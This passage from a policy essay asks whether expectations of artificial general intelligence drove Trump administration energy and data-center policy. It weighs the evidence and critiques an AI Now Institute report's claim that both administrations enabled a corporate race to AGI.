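There is also evidence that expectations of AGI did not drive these policies. Trump didn't take up the subject when Son and Altman raised it, and his AI adviser thought the talk of rapid takeoff was wrong. His permitting order sets no opening date for any data center. Most of his nuclear program would not supply power until the mid-2030s or later because reactors take so long to build, and his support for coal goes back to 2016. His officials also held back solar farms, some of which could have supplied power before 2028. An administration preparing for AGI in two or three years would not have done that unless it was very careless.

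The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that under both Biden and Trump the government has acted as "chief enabler" of US companies in a race to AGI. Both administrations did help those companies. As evidence that AGI was the goal, the institute cites Klein's interview with Buchanan and Trump's January 2025 order on AI dominance. The interview is decent evidence about Biden's advisers, but Trump's order doesn't mention AGI, so it can't show that Trump had the same goal.

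AGI expectations influenced Trump's policy more through the companies than directly. Company leaders' expectations of AGI led them to plan much larger data centers, and officials could respond to the resulting demand for power without any view about AGI. For example, Wright could make his request to FERC knowing only that very large customers were waiting for connections.

It is hard to say how much of the policy depended on expectations of AGI, because the companies also wanted to serve customers and impress investors. If their leaders had expected AI progress to stall in 2025, they would surely have asked for much less power. Trump would probably still have supported coal, gas and nuclear plants, but he would have found it harder to explain why the country suddenly needed so many.
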